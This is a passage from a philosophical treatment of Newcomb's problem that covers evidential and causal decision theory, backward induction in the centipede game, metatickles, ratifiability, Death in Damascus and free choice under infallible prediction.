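Some agents might be rational by nature, so that there is no possible world in which they choose irrationally. For such an agent □I is true, and the repaired argument applies to her. If two-boxing is rational, she has neither a world 2 nor a third world with an empty box. By premises 5 and 6, she can't face Newcomb's problem.

I think we have to concede this objection, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the original one. It follows only that whoever faces the problem could have been irrational, which is true of ordinary people and also of an ideally rational agent who could lapse but never does. It doesn't follow that anyone who faces the problem is irrational.

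An agent who is rational by nature would also have no choice between a $10 bill and a $5 bill, so her trouble has little to do with the predictor. She would still have choices when two acts were equally good, and she might have acted differently if her beliefs or aims had been different. Fourny and colleagues similarly assume that if a player in their theory had moved differently, that move would have been the rational one and the other players would have anticipated it. A world 2 of that kind contains no irrationality. But Newcomb's problem specifies what the agent believes about the predictor and that she cares only about money. If those facts settle which act is rational, an agent who is rational by nature can perform only that act.

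An agent who could not possibly be irrational would need more than a device in her brain that blocked every irrational intention, because the device could fail. Her rationality would have to belong to her nature, as some theologians have thought goodness belongs to God's. That description contains no obvious contradiction, although perfections are not always compatible. Baker argues that a perfectly rational agent can't also be omniscient, since she would already know what she was going to do and so could not rationally deliberate about it. But that argument depends on her omniscience, so it doesn't exclude an agent who is rational by nature and doesn't know many things, including what she will do next.

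Even if an agent who couldn't choose irrationally is conceivable, decision theory doesn't need her. Some theories of practical reasons do appeal to an ideal agent. On Michael Smith's view, as Baker presents it, what you have most reason to do depends on what your omniscient and perfectly rational counterpart would do or advise. EDT and CDT instead rank an agent's options by her own probabilities and values. To call two-boxing rational is to rank it above one-boxing, so both acts must be among her options. An ideally rational agent always picks the highest-ranked option, but the theories don't need to assume that she couldn't have picked another.

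### Moves that only an irrational player would make

Game theorists have argued for decades about irrationality that never happens, because backward induction, a standard method of solving games, depends on it. The method is to reason from the last round to the first, and rational players who reason this way defect throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of the moves they must consider come up only if somebody has already been irrational.

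The usual example is Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, which *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger 2001) describes with stacks of coins. Ann starts with two stacks, one of $2 and one of $1. She can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller, which ends the game, or pass both stacks to him. If she passes, an umpire adds $2 to the larger stack, and Bob has the same decision with stacks of $4 and $1. If he passes too, the umpire adds $2 to the smaller stack, and Ann decides between taking $4 and passing again. If she passes a second time, the umpire adds $2 to the larger stack and Bob has to take it.

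| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at her first turn | $2 | $1 |
| Bob takes at his turn | $1 | $4 |
| Ann takes at her second turn | $4 | $3 |
| Ann passes at her second turn | $3 | $6 |

Ann would take at her second turn, because she would get $4 by taking and $3 by passing. Bob expects this, so he would also take at his turn, getting $4 instead of $3. Ann therefore expects only $1 if she passes at her first turn, so she takes the $2 at once. Both players would have done better if the game had reached her second turn. Brandenburger adds that people in laboratory experiments don't play as backward induction predicts.

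Ann takes the $2 because of what she thinks Bob would do on his turn. But Bob gets a turn only if Ann passes, and by this reasoning a rational Ann never passes. If she does pass, Bob has some reason to doubt that she will be rational next time. Suppose he gives probability x to her passing again. Passing is then worth 6x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 3x dollars to him, which is more than $4 if x is greater than 1/3. If Ann gives probability y to Bob's passing, her plan to pass now and take later is worth 4y + (1 − y) = 1 + 3y dollars, which is more than $2 if y is greater than 1/3.

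So it may be rational for Ann to pass if Bob would respond by doubting her rationality. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, find the same threshold of 1/3 in a version that pays Bob a dollar less throughout.

The irrationality can be even more remote. In one of Brandenburger's examples, Ann plans to pass once and then take the $4. She is certain that Bob will pass, because she believes he sees a 50% chance that she will pass twice, which would make passing worth $4.50 to him. In fact Bob expects her to take the $4, so he takes his $4 first and leaves her with $1. Both players are rational, and each believes the other is. Irrationality enters only because Ann mistakenly thinks Bob suspects her of it.

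*Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (Aumann 1995) proved that such cases disappear if rationality is common knowledge, which means all players are rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on. Play then follows backward induction. The proof assumes what Aumann calls substantive rationality: each player would act rationally at every point where she might have to move, including points she knows play won't reach.

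Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks that Aumann analysed the wrong model. He argues that a model of a player has to leave room for irrational behaviour. A rational player stays on the path of backward induction because of what would happen if she left it. Leaving it would be evidence that she is irrational, which the other players would be foolish to ignore. Aumann insists that his theorem implies nothing about what players would do off the path. Binmore replies that the theorem then can't explain why staying on the path is rational either.

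Binmore also defends an equilibrium that backward induction excludes. The first player ends the game at once, but the second player would pass with probability 1/3 if he had a turn. With the coins above, Ann would then expect exactly $2 on average from passing. She takes the $2, although passing would have been equally rational.

Binmore's demand supports the reply to the six-premise argument. To explain why taking both boxes is rational, a causal theorist has to consider what would happen if the agent took only one, which is irrational by CDT's standard. A model without this possibility would omit the reason for two-boxing. The parallel is only partial, because Bob moves after Ann and can learn from her lapse, whereas the predictor has already moved. The worry about what other players would infer therefore doesn't apply to the predictor.

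Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, makes fun of Aumann's assumption by comparing it to Humpty Dumpty's certainty that he won't fall off his wall and that the king's men would pick him up if he did. In Aumann's model, a deviation would violate common knowledge of rationality, yet the players know that common knowledge of rationality would hold for the rest of the game. Samet grants that Aumann may define rationality as he likes, but points out that this definition tests players by their choices in counterfactual worlds as well as in the actual one.

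In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann answered the critics with a proof that assumes rationality only at points that play reaches. If the game could reach Ann's second turn, she would take the $4 there, so Bob, who knows this, would have passed up $4 for $3, which is irrational. If the game could reach Bob's turn but go no further, Ann would have passed up $2 for $1, knowing that Bob would take. So the game ends at her first turn. Aumann points out that this proof doesn't extend to every game of this kind. It also shows only that passing conflicts with common knowledge of rationality. It doesn't settle what Ann thinks would happen if she passed, which is what Binmore wanted explained.

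Robert Stalnaker constructed a model in which rationality is common knowledge and players still depart from backward induction. Halpern (2016) argues in *Substantive rationality and backward induction* that this doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if she were to reach this point, she would be rational there" differently. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that Halpern represents the difference with a function that maps the actual state and a point in the game to another state. On Stalnaker's interpretation, a player has to be rational in that other state. Whether common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction therefore depends, as with the predictor, on what one holds fixed when imagining a choice that nobody makes.

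Sobel's subjunctive reading of rationality, on which players would be rational whatever happened, still presupposes that a player could lapse. The claim that Ann would be rational at her second turn is about what she would do after passing at her first, and by backward induction that pass was irrational. An agent who is rational in this sense would recover at once from any lapse. Sobel stresses in *Backward-Induction Arguments* that the restored argument has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

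Mintoff (1999), in *Decision-making and the backward induction argument*, tries to use a weaker assumption. His players don't have to believe that they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they don't believe that they will be irrational. He relies on the idea that a decision justifies a revocable presumption about how one will behave. Binmore could answer that an unexpected pass is a good reason to revoke it.

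### Small mistakes

In Reinhard Selten's 1975 approach, players can move irrationally, but the others learn nothing from it. Each player has a tiny chance ε of making the wrong move by mistake, and the solution is the limit of play as ε shrinks to zero. Every point in the game then has some chance of being reached, so it matters what each player would do there. If Ann passes by mistake, the chance that she will make the same mistake at her second turn is still only ε. Passing is worth 3 + 3ε dollars to Bob, which is less than $4 as long as ε is below 1/3, so he takes the money and the conclusion of backward induction still holds.

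This result depends on treating Ann's two mistakes as independent. Asheim and Brunnschweiler explain that Selten gets it by treating each player as a series of agents who each move only once. They illustrate this by giving Ann's second turn to a third player with the same payoffs. Bob can learn nothing about the third player from what Ann did, so he expects the third player to take the money. If Ann has both turns, he may suspect that someone who passed once is likely to pass again. Whether backward induction holds therefore depends partly on whether one mistake makes another more likely.

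Mistakes of the kind Selten describes would not give the agent in Newcomb's problem a second option. If she decides to take both boxes but fumbles one, she has not chosen to take only the other. For the reply to work, there must be a possible world in which she decides on the irrational act.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler also show how someone can be certain that an act won't happen and still treat it as possible. They represent a player's beliefs as a list of probability distributions, μ₁, μ₂ and so on. The player compares strategies by their expected payoffs under μ₁, using μ₂ only to break ties and μ₃ only if strategies are still tied. An act can have probability zero under μ₁ and still be "subjectively possible" because a later distribution gives it positive probability.

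The same beliefs can be expressed with an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. This helps with a problem for EDT, whose formula is undefined for an act with probability zero. Suppose the agent gives one-boxing an infinitesimal probability ε, and the predictor's accuracy is p. The probability that she takes one box and finds the million is then εp, so Pr(million | one-boxing) = εp/ε = p. Her probability of taking both boxes is 1 − ε, which is greater than every real number below 1, but she can still calculate that taking one would be worth 1,000,000p dollars.

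## Whether an agent who knows she is rational can still deliberate

Suppose an agent is certain that she will do what is rational, and has worked out that two-boxing is rational. She is then certain that she will take both boxes, so one-boxing has probability zero for her. EDT's formula then breaks down, as noted earlier. With M again for the proposition that the million is in the opaque box, it needs

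Pr(M | one-boxing) = Pr(M & one-boxing) / Pr(one-boxing) = 0/0,

which is undefined. This is different from saying that one-boxing is worth nothing. If it were worth $0 to her, she could compare that with the $1,000 she expects from two-boxing and see that she had chosen well. As things are, she has no figure to compare.

Someone who follows EDT has the same difficulty in reverse. Once she is certain that she will take one box, two-boxing has probability zero. EDT's formula divides by that probability, so she can no longer use it to check that one-boxing is better. CDT avoids the division because it uses the unconditional probability of M, which is 1 − p for an agent who is certain she will take both boxes and thinks the predictor's accuracy is p. But an agent who can use CDT to calculate the value of one-boxing may still be unable to treat it as open.

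Certainty that she is rational isn't enough to create the difficulty. An agent who is sure she will act rationally, but can't decide between EDT and CDT, still gives both acts some probability. Being certain that one follows a particular theory also takes unusual confidence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a rival to both theories, on which an agent considers what would happen if her decision theory recommended a different act. A blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, questions their assumption that the agent is certain she follows their theory. She could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the other act, since some possible agents do.

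Maitzen and Wilson use the division by zero against Newcomb's problem itself, in reply to the objection that the problem doesn't need a predictor, only an agent who accepts certain conditional probabilities, such as a high Pr(M | one-boxing) and a low Pr(M | two-boxing). If she didn't accept that Pr(M | one-boxing) is high, she would take both boxes, so one-boxing would have probability zero and Pr(M | one-boxing) would be undefined. She can accept that it is high only if it is defined, and it is defined only if she gives one-boxing a nonzero probability. But if she is rational, she will do that only if she already accepts that Pr(M | one-boxing) is high. They regard this as an infinite regress, like the one they find in the description of the problem.

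The two beliefs depend on each other, but an agent can still hold both. If she starts out undecided, she can give each act a probability of one half and treat the predictor's record as evidence about people who choose either one. The argument is more troubling for an agent who already gives one-boxing a probability of zero, because ordinary updating on evidence never raises a probability from zero.

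### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

One response is that an agent shouldn't assign any probabilities to her own acts while she deliberates, even probabilities short of certainty. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". As Baker reports, Levi argues that a rational agent who gave her options any probabilities would have to give each of them 0 or 1.

Levi considers an agent who knows her own beliefs and aims, makes no mistakes in calculating, and is certain she will choose an act that her theory permits. She therefore gives probability zero to every act the theory forbids. Levi holds that an act is not an option for her if she is certain she won't do it, so her only options are permitted ones and the theory has nothing to rule out. This argument is close to the six-premise argument but needs no predictor. Levi also draws a different conclusion, that an agent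 can be rational but can't be certain beforehand that she will choose a permitted act.

Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar view by considering bets. A common way to measure how strongly someone believes a claim is to ask what she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If she would pay up to 30 cents, her probability is 0.3. Suppose the ticket pays $1 if she takes both boxes. If she prefers to take both anyway, she will pay anything below $1 and then collect. If she much prefers to take one box, she won't buy the ticket at any price. Her price depends on which act she prefers and by how much, so it doesn't measure a degree of belief. Spohn adds that she has no use for probabilities of her own acts, since she chooses by comparing what the acts are worth.

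Włodek Rabinowicz examined both men's arguments and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. James Joyce objects that the betting argument relies on a faulty account of how to measure belief. Even if a bet would interfere with the belief it is supposed to measure, the agent may still have that belief. Joyce thinks that CDT doesn't require an agent to predict her own acts, but that she needs beliefs about her decisions in order to act on them. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling because coming to believe "I'll take both" is part of deciding to take both. Alan Hájek goes further and holds that an agent can rationally assign probabilities to her options while deliberating. Someone who has ordered the same dish on her last fifty visits to a restaurant can consider the menu seriously and still think she will probably order it again.

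Hájek and Joyce seem right about intermediate probabilities. People often have a fair idea of what they will end up doing while they are still wondering what to do. It is harder to defend the claim that someone can deliberate when she is certain of what she will do. Baker distinguishes knowing what one will do because one has decided from knowing it on some other basis, such as a brain scan, an oracle or past experience. Knowledge of the first kind comes from deliberation, so it can't threaten it. Baker thinks that certainty of the second kind makes further deliberation pointless. Anything less than certainty might not, because someone who knows that she never finishes a paper without a deadline can still hope that thinking about her reasons will be the start of "the exercise of backbone".

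The agent who knows she is rational falls between Baker's two cases. Her belief that she will act rationally comes from experience, but on its own it doesn't tell her how many boxes she will take. To find that out, she has to work out which act is rational, and that is deliberation. Her certainty that she will two-box therefore comes at the end of her deliberation and doesn't prevent it. If she settled the question years ago in a seminar and now only remembers the answer, she is certain before she deliberates, but she could still reopen the question, as Neal's version of the problem explicitly allows.

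### The metatickle defence

Even without certainty, an agent's knowledge of herself might change what evidence her act gives her. Ellery Eells argued that it would, in a way that makes EDT and CDT agree. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains the name of Eells's "metatickle" argument with an example. Suppose the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the predictor has left the million. Once she knows whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Real agents don't get such tickles, but Eells thought that an ideal agent's full knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, the metatickle, always plays the same role.

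His usual example is a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. A simple application of EDT advises against smoking, because smoking is a sign of the gene. Let C be the common cause, A the act, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells held that C can influence what she does only through her beliefs and desires, so that

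Pr(A | T & C) = Pr(A | T & not-C).

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so Pr(C | A & T) = Pr(C | T). If the agent knows T, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, and EDT permits her to smoke. In Newcomb's problem, C is whatever the predictor detected. An agent who knows T assigns the million the same probability whichever act she considers, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under both EDT and CDT.

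The argument assumes that the predictor's evidence bears on her act only through her beliefs and desires. But two people with the same beliefs and the same love of money could choose differently because one follows EDT and the other CDT. Eells, whom Khan quotes, answers that the agent takes the causes of her rationality, such as her training and her genes, to overwhelm any influence of C on how she decides. That is plausible for a gene that produces a taste for tobacco, but much less so for a predictor that scans brains, since how an agent decides is the obvious thing for it to look for.

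The defence is also hard to apply to a predictor that is never wrong. If the agent is certain that the forecast matches her act, and gives both acts a nonzero probability, then Pr(M | one-boxing) is 1 and Pr(M | two-boxing) is 0, whatever else she knows about herself. The link between her act and M can disappear only if T makes one act certain, and then one of these conditional probabilities is undefined. So Eells needs an agent who has some doubt about the predictor. Neal's rule that self-knowledge may not change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy excludes the defence.

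Later writers have tried to describe how an agent would come to know her own reasons. In a model by Brian Skyrms, her probability of two-boxing changes as she deliberates, at a rate proportional to the difference between what the two acts are currently worth:

dPr(two-boxing)/dt ∝ V(two-boxing) − V(one-boxing).

As the agent leans towards one-boxing, she becomes more confident that the million is there, which makes taking both boxes look better. She stops when she is certain of one act or when the two are worth the same, so she may stop while still undecided. Critics used models like this against Eells. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger offers what he calls a modest defence of Eells. He argues that, on an adequate account of deliberation, her act stops being evidence about the box. In his model she reaches the metatickle by deliberating, so she doesn't need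 to have it at the start.

With the usual amounts, EDT can recommend two-boxing even if she still treats her act as slight evidence about the million. Let d be Pr(M | one-boxing) − Pr(M | two-boxing), the difference her act makes to her confidence in the million. The expected payoff of two-boxing is higher by 1,000 − 1,000,000d dollars, so EDT recommends it whenever d is below 0.001.

Eells reconciles the theories by letting the evidential link disappear, so that EDT agrees with CDT. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, instead tries to make CDT agree with EDT in the strangest versions of Newcomb's problem. He ties the notion of causation to the conditional probabilities an agent should use in deciding, so CDT recommends one-boxing in those versions. In more realistic cases, his proposal agrees with traditional causal theorists.

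### Popcorn

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants for the sake of argument that ideal deliberation always makes the agent's act independent of the state of the world. He objects that EDT can still recommend the wrong act when no act dominates, as is the case in many choices. EDT gets Newcomb's problem right, by causal theorists' standards, only because two-boxing dominates. Once the act and the state are independent, two-boxing is better whatever the agent thinks is in the box.

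In his example, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that whenever there is popcorn, the screen flashes the word POPCORN!!! too fast for anyone to notice, and that he will go to buy some if and only if the signal influences him.

| | There is popcorn | There is none |
|---|---|---|
| **He goes** | very good | very bad |
| **He stays** | bad | so-so |

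He should stay in his seat, because there is almost certainly no popcorn to buy. But going would be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT favours going. If he then deliberates as Eells recommends, he notices that he is inclined to go, takes this as evidence that there is popcorn, and becomes still more inclined to go. He ends up convinced that there is popcorn and goes to buy it, though there is almost certainly none. As Eells promised, his act may by then give him no further evidence about the popcorn, but only because he is already convinced that it is there.

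This seems a decisive objection to the claim that EDT and CDT never disagree for an ideal agent, though it leaves open whether they disagree in Newcomb's problem. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, adds that even when ideal followers of the two theories would do the same things, they would sometimes hope for different things. A person watching a friend in front of the boxes might hope that the friend takes only one box, because that would be a sign that the million is there. Sobel thinks this matters if a theory of what to choose should fit with a theory of what to want.

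The metatickle also depends on how an agent might fail to carry out her choice. Suppose two prisoners, each deciding whether to inform on the other, think alike and know it. Each might know her own reasons well enough to conclude that her choice is no further evidence about the other's. But Bas van Fraassen imagined a case in which, if one decides to inform and fails to, the other has probably failed as well. Knowing her own reasons doesn't help her with this correlation, because her reasons don't cause the failure.

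Eells and Elliott Sober replied that the theory of rational choice hardly applies to someone whose slips are arranged to fit the state of the world, and that EDT goes wrong only to the extent that it doesn't apply. Brad Armendt rejects this reply in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*. He agrees that there is little point in advising an agent who would do the same thing however she deliberated. But an agent's slips can be correlated with the other prisoner's and still be rare, and then her decision matters a good deal.

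### The Cosmic Ray Problem

If an agent might slip and do the irrational thing because something went wrong in her head, the irrational act has a positive probability, and EDT can give it a value. This seems to help with the zero-probability problem, but the Cosmic Ray Problem, from a LessWrong discussion of an "impossible" Newcomb problem, shows what is wrong with this solution.

An agent who follows EDT can take either $1 or $100. She is confident that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had damaged her brain, and such damage would cost her $1,000. Taking the $100 would therefore be news that she had gained $100 and lost $1,000:

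- Taking $100: 100 − 1,000 = −$900
- Taking $1: about $1, since nothing suggests that a ray has struck

So she takes the $1. Her belief about herself is also correct, because she does take the $1 unless a ray has struck.

If she had started with the opposite belief, it would have been correct too. Suppose she expects to take the $100 unless a ray has damaged her. Taking the $100 is then worth about $100, while taking the $1 would be a sign of damage and worth 1 − 1,000 = −$999. Which sum she takes under EDT therefore depends on what she expected of herself. CDT recommends the $100 whatever she expected, because her choice doesn't affect whether a ray has already struck, and the $100 is better by $99 either way. Gaifman's rule against circular reasoning addresses this general kind of problem.

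A ray strong enough to reverse a decision would reverse it in either direction. So before the agent has any idea what she intends, both acts are equally likely to be signs of damage, the $1,000 counts equally against each, and she prefers the $100. But this doesn't help an agent who is already sure that she is the sort of person who takes the $1.

She could also occasionally take the $100 at random, so that taking it isn't always a sign of damage. How often she would have to do this depends on how common the rays are. If a ray strikes with probability r and she takes the $100 at random with probability e, the chance that a ray made her take it is r/(r + e). If r is one in a million and e is one in a billion, that chance is 99.9%, and the $100 is still worth about −$899. She prefers the $100 only if random choices are at least about nine times as common as rays. This remedy has a further drawback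 in Newcomb's problem, because Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.

The malfunction makes the formula usable, but the resulting −$900 measures how bad it would be for the agent to be damaged, when she wanted to know how good it would be to take the $100. The same problem can arise with the predictor. If she would take one box only because of damage that the predictor couldn't foresee, she should expect the box to be empty, so under EDT she should take both. If the predictor foresees damage as reliably as the rest of her behaviour, one-boxing is worth almost a million. Giving one-boxing an infinitesimal probability, as suggested earlier, therefore preserves EDT's usual recommendation to one-box only if the predictor is as accurate about her rarest lapses as about her normal behaviour.

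A ray also would not give a rational agent the second option that the reply to the six-premise argument requires, because she would not have decided on the irrational act by weighing her reasons, just as she would not have with Selten's mistakes.

### The committed two-boxer

The case for one-boxing in *Two-boxing is irrational* depends on the undefined probability. The paper considers a "committed" two-boxer, who has decided to take both boxes but hasn't yet done so.

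The two-boxer can't say that he will get the most money by taking both, because he has believed all along that he would get a million by taking one. Deciding to two-box made the probability of the million given one-boxing undefined, but didn't lower it, so he has gained no reason to deny that one-boxing would get him more than nothing. The only reason he has left is his aim of getting more than he would by one-boxing, and according to the article, that aim can't justify an act on its own.

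Its example is a businessman who wants only to do better than his rival would have done in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million with honest effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. Together, his aim and this belief give him a second aim, to make more than $1 million, which he can state without mentioning what would have happened. That rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to choose one of the other two over the other. The committed two-boxer believes that if he were to one-box he would get nothing, so his corresponding aim is to get more than nothing. He can't deny that he would achieve that by taking one box.

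The agent in Newcomb's problem can't justify taking both boxes by saying that she wants the $1,000 in the transparent one, because she cares only about how much money she ends up with, not which box it comes from. By contrast, the article accepts that a farmer who refuses to help his neighbour gives a good reason if he says that he wants a day's rest.

The argument reasonably assumes that an agent can keep a belief after EDT's formula stops giving it a value. Someone who has decided to take a $10 bill still believes that she would have only $5 if she took a $5 bill instead, even though she is certain that she won't. People evidently have beliefs about what follows from acts they have ruled out. This is a reason to doubt that conditional probability is always a quotient, and some philosophers therefore treat it as basic. On this view, an agent who is certain of her choice can still say what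 the alternative is worth.

But if we allow the committed two-boxer beliefs about one-boxing, he has two. He believes, from the predictor's record, that one-boxers get a million. He also believes that the opaque box in front of him is empty, and that he will get nothing if he takes it alone. The article lets him use only the first belief in a plainly stated aim, and confines the second to what *would* happen. A causal theorist would say that the second belief is the one that matters, because it concerns the box he can take. The restriction on aims therefore assumes much of what the two sides disagree about, though it makes clear what a two-boxer must be prepared to say.

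### Choices that survive being predicted, and choices that don't

Richard Jeffrey, whose version of EDT is the standard one, also thought that agents should judge an act from the standpoint of someone who has decided on it. He called an act ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, it is worth at least as much as any alternative. In Sobel's notation, where a* is the decision to do a, the act a is ratifiable if

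Des(a | a*) ≥ Des(b | a*) for every alternative b,

where "Des" is the value EDT gives an act. The test favours two-boxing. Once an agent has decided on one box, she expects the million to be there and would do better to take both. If she has decided on both, she expects an empty box and still does better to take both. So Jeffrey's committed two-boxer is content with her choice, unlike the one in *Two-boxing is irrational*.

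Jeffrey separates a decision from the act itself, so that an agent can assign a value to an act she has decided against. She can be certain of her decision and still give some probability to doing the other thing, because something might prevent her from carrying the decision out. That brings back the trouble with slips. In van Fraassen's prisoners example, an agent who has decided to inform and then learns that she won't has evidence that the other prisoner won't inform either, so informing is not ratifiable. Sobel thinks this example is possible but contrived, since a stroke or a passing truck would hardly stop both prisoners at once. His popcorn case is more natural. If the man has decided to stay and then finds himself going, the most likely explanation is that the signal has flashed and there is popcorn. By Jeffrey's test, going is therefore ratifiable and staying is not. Jeffrey had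 given up the test as a general solution by 1983.

In some problems no act passes the test. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced. Death's appointment book lists a time and a place for each person, and a person dies if she is at her listed place at that time. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death is very good at predicting which she will do. In Khan's version, surviving is worth 10 units to her and the journey subtracts 1.

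| | Death will be in Damascus | Death will be in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays** | 0 | 10 |
| **She flees** | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. If Tereza is certain that she will stay, then by CDT's calculation staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9, so she should flee. If she is certain that she will flee, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9, so she should stay. Each choice looks wrong as soon as she predicts it. Khan says that Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was the correct result.

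Joyce's version of CDT has her keep adjusting her probabilities until neither act looks better, and then use a random device if she has one. With these payoffs, the two acts look equally good when she assigns a probability of 0.45 to Death being in Aleppo, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.449 that she flees. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't seem to match the payoffs in her table.) In the models of Skyrms and Huttegger, she can't choose a random device and remains undecided.

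EDT tells Tereza to stay, because she will almost certainly die either way and might as well save herself the journey. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls this answer "rather obvious" in a version where the trip costs $1,000. It argues that a follower of CDT who expects to stay, and therefore wants to leave, is reasoning as though Death could predict everything about him except his final decision. A causal theorist could deny that he assumes this. He believes that Death has already chosen a city, and he wants to be in the other one. But he also knows that Death will have foreseen this reasoning, so the reply doesn't give him a point at which he can stop deliberating.

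The case also limits how far self-knowledge can support Eells's defence. Khan applies Huttegger's model to it and finds that EDT and CDT no longer reliably agree. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y the probability that he is there given that she flees. According to EDT, staying is worth 10x and fleeing 9 − 10y, so she is indifferent when x + y = 0.9. If deliberation breaks the link between her act and Death's location, x and y become equal, but staying is then better if their shared value is above 0.45, and fleeing is better if it is below. In Newcomb's problem the shared value doesn't matter, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 whenever the two probabilities are equal. Khan proves that, in a wide range of problems with two acts and two states, one can tell in advance from the position of such points of indifference whether the details of the metatickle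 matter.

If CDT is correct, Tereza can't use her certainty that she is rational to become certain of what she will do in Death in Damascus, because being certain of her choice would give her a reason to do something else. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who is certain that she is rational can predict her choice, since expecting to take both boxes gives her no reason to take only one.

In other problems, the rational choice depends on how far the agent has gone in predicting herself. Armendt discusses an example by Eells and William Harper in which the agent has three possible acts, including C, and an accurate predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C.

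| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast some other act |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | 4 | 2 |

CDT recommends B if she gives the forecast of C a probability below 1/3, C if the probability is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is higher. Only B is ratifiable. If she decides on A, she should expect that the predictor didn't forecast C, and then B is better; if she decides on C, then A is better. Eells and Harper conclude that B is the right choice and that CDT needs an extra rule to secure it. Armendt disagrees. In his view, if she now thinks it likely that the predictor forecast C, she should take A. If she then notices that she is about to take A, she has new evidence about the forecast, and CDT requires her to use it. An agent who learns from watching herself may then settle on B while another with the same initial beliefs takes A, and Armendt doesn't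 consider this a flaw in CDT. If he is right, it can still be true that exactly one of the two acts is rational in Newcomb's problem, where self-prediction doesn't change CDT's answer. But in general, which act is rational depends on how much the agent has already worked out about what she will do.

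## Choosing freely when the prediction cannot be wrong

The agent could have acted against the forecast if the predictor is merely inerrant, but this reply to the six-premise argument fails if the predictor is infallible. If an infallible predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes, she can leave the $1,000 behind only if she can do something that would have required a different forecast.

### No choice to assess

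The obvious objection is that nobody, rational or irrational, can choose differently from what an infallible predictor has predicted, so the agent has no choice. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes the philosopher Don Locke, who argued that once an infallible predictor has made a prediction, it is as impossible for the agent to choose differently as it is for the predictor to have predicted differently. If so, what she does is neither rational nor irrational, just as a sneeze is neither. Someone who makes this objection accepts premise 5, that a choice needs at least two open options, but rejects premise 6, that Newcomb's problem offers a choice.

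Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, who favour one-boxing, thought that free choice would be an illusion for anyone facing a predictor who cannot be wrong, but that "one has to behave as if free choice exists".

Another version of the objection replaces the agent with a short computer program, and the predictor with a programmer who reads the code before filling the boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that anyone writing the program should make it take one box. Once the program is running, there seems to be no further question about what it should do. On this view, a person facing a perfect predictor is in the same position. She made her decision earlier, at the last moment when she could still affect what the predictor would find, and reaching for the box only carries it out.

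Her earlier decision was predictable too. A perfect predictor could have made its forecast before she heard of the problem, and it would have had to foresee everything she later thought about it. So if perfect prediction means that she isn't deciding in front of the boxes, she wasn't deciding earlier either. It seems more likely that the short program isn't deciding because it doesn't compare anything. It prints the same answer whatever the boxes hold. If a program worked out what each act would bring and picked the better one, it would make sense to ask whether its method of comparison was correct, even if somebody had already read the code.

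The objection can be raised even if the predictor is imperfect, because one might think that an act isn't free if someone else can foresee it better than chance, however hard the agent tries to avoid this. *Contingent free choice* (Fourny 2019) defines a demanding notion of this kind. A choice is "independent" if it makes no difference to anything it could not have caused. That is, for every act A open to the agent and every claim Q about such things, Pr(Q | A) = Pr(Q), and Q would still have had the same truth value if she had chosen differently.

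Let Q be the proposition that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. If the predictor's accuracy is p, Q has probability p given that she takes one box and 1 − p given that she takes both. These are equal only if p is one half. If free choice requires them to be equal, a predictor that is right 60% of the time deprives her of it just as a perfect one does. *The philosopher's paradox* makes the related point in a footnote that if a free decision must be completely independent of all earlier events, Newcomb's problem is incoherent or needs a supernatural predictor.

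Fourny thinks a weaker notion is equally reasonable. A choice is "contingent" if there is a possible world in which the agent acts otherwise, and the prediction may be correct in that world too. On his account, two-boxers assume independent choice and one-boxers assume contingent choice. (His main interest is physics, where arguments that no theory could predict better than quantum theory assume that experimenters choose their measurements independently.)

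### Being predicted and being prevented

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if determinism is true, and they answer the objection by distinguishing between predicting an act and preventing the alternative. A locked door stops a person who decides to leave, but nothing holds her back if someone only foresees that she will stay. She stays because she wants to, and the forecaster is right because he knows what she wants. James Cargile, whom Craig quotes, wrote that the player is free and "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

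A two-boxer whom the predictor foresees hasn't even tried to escape. Proving the forecast wrong would have cost her $1,000.

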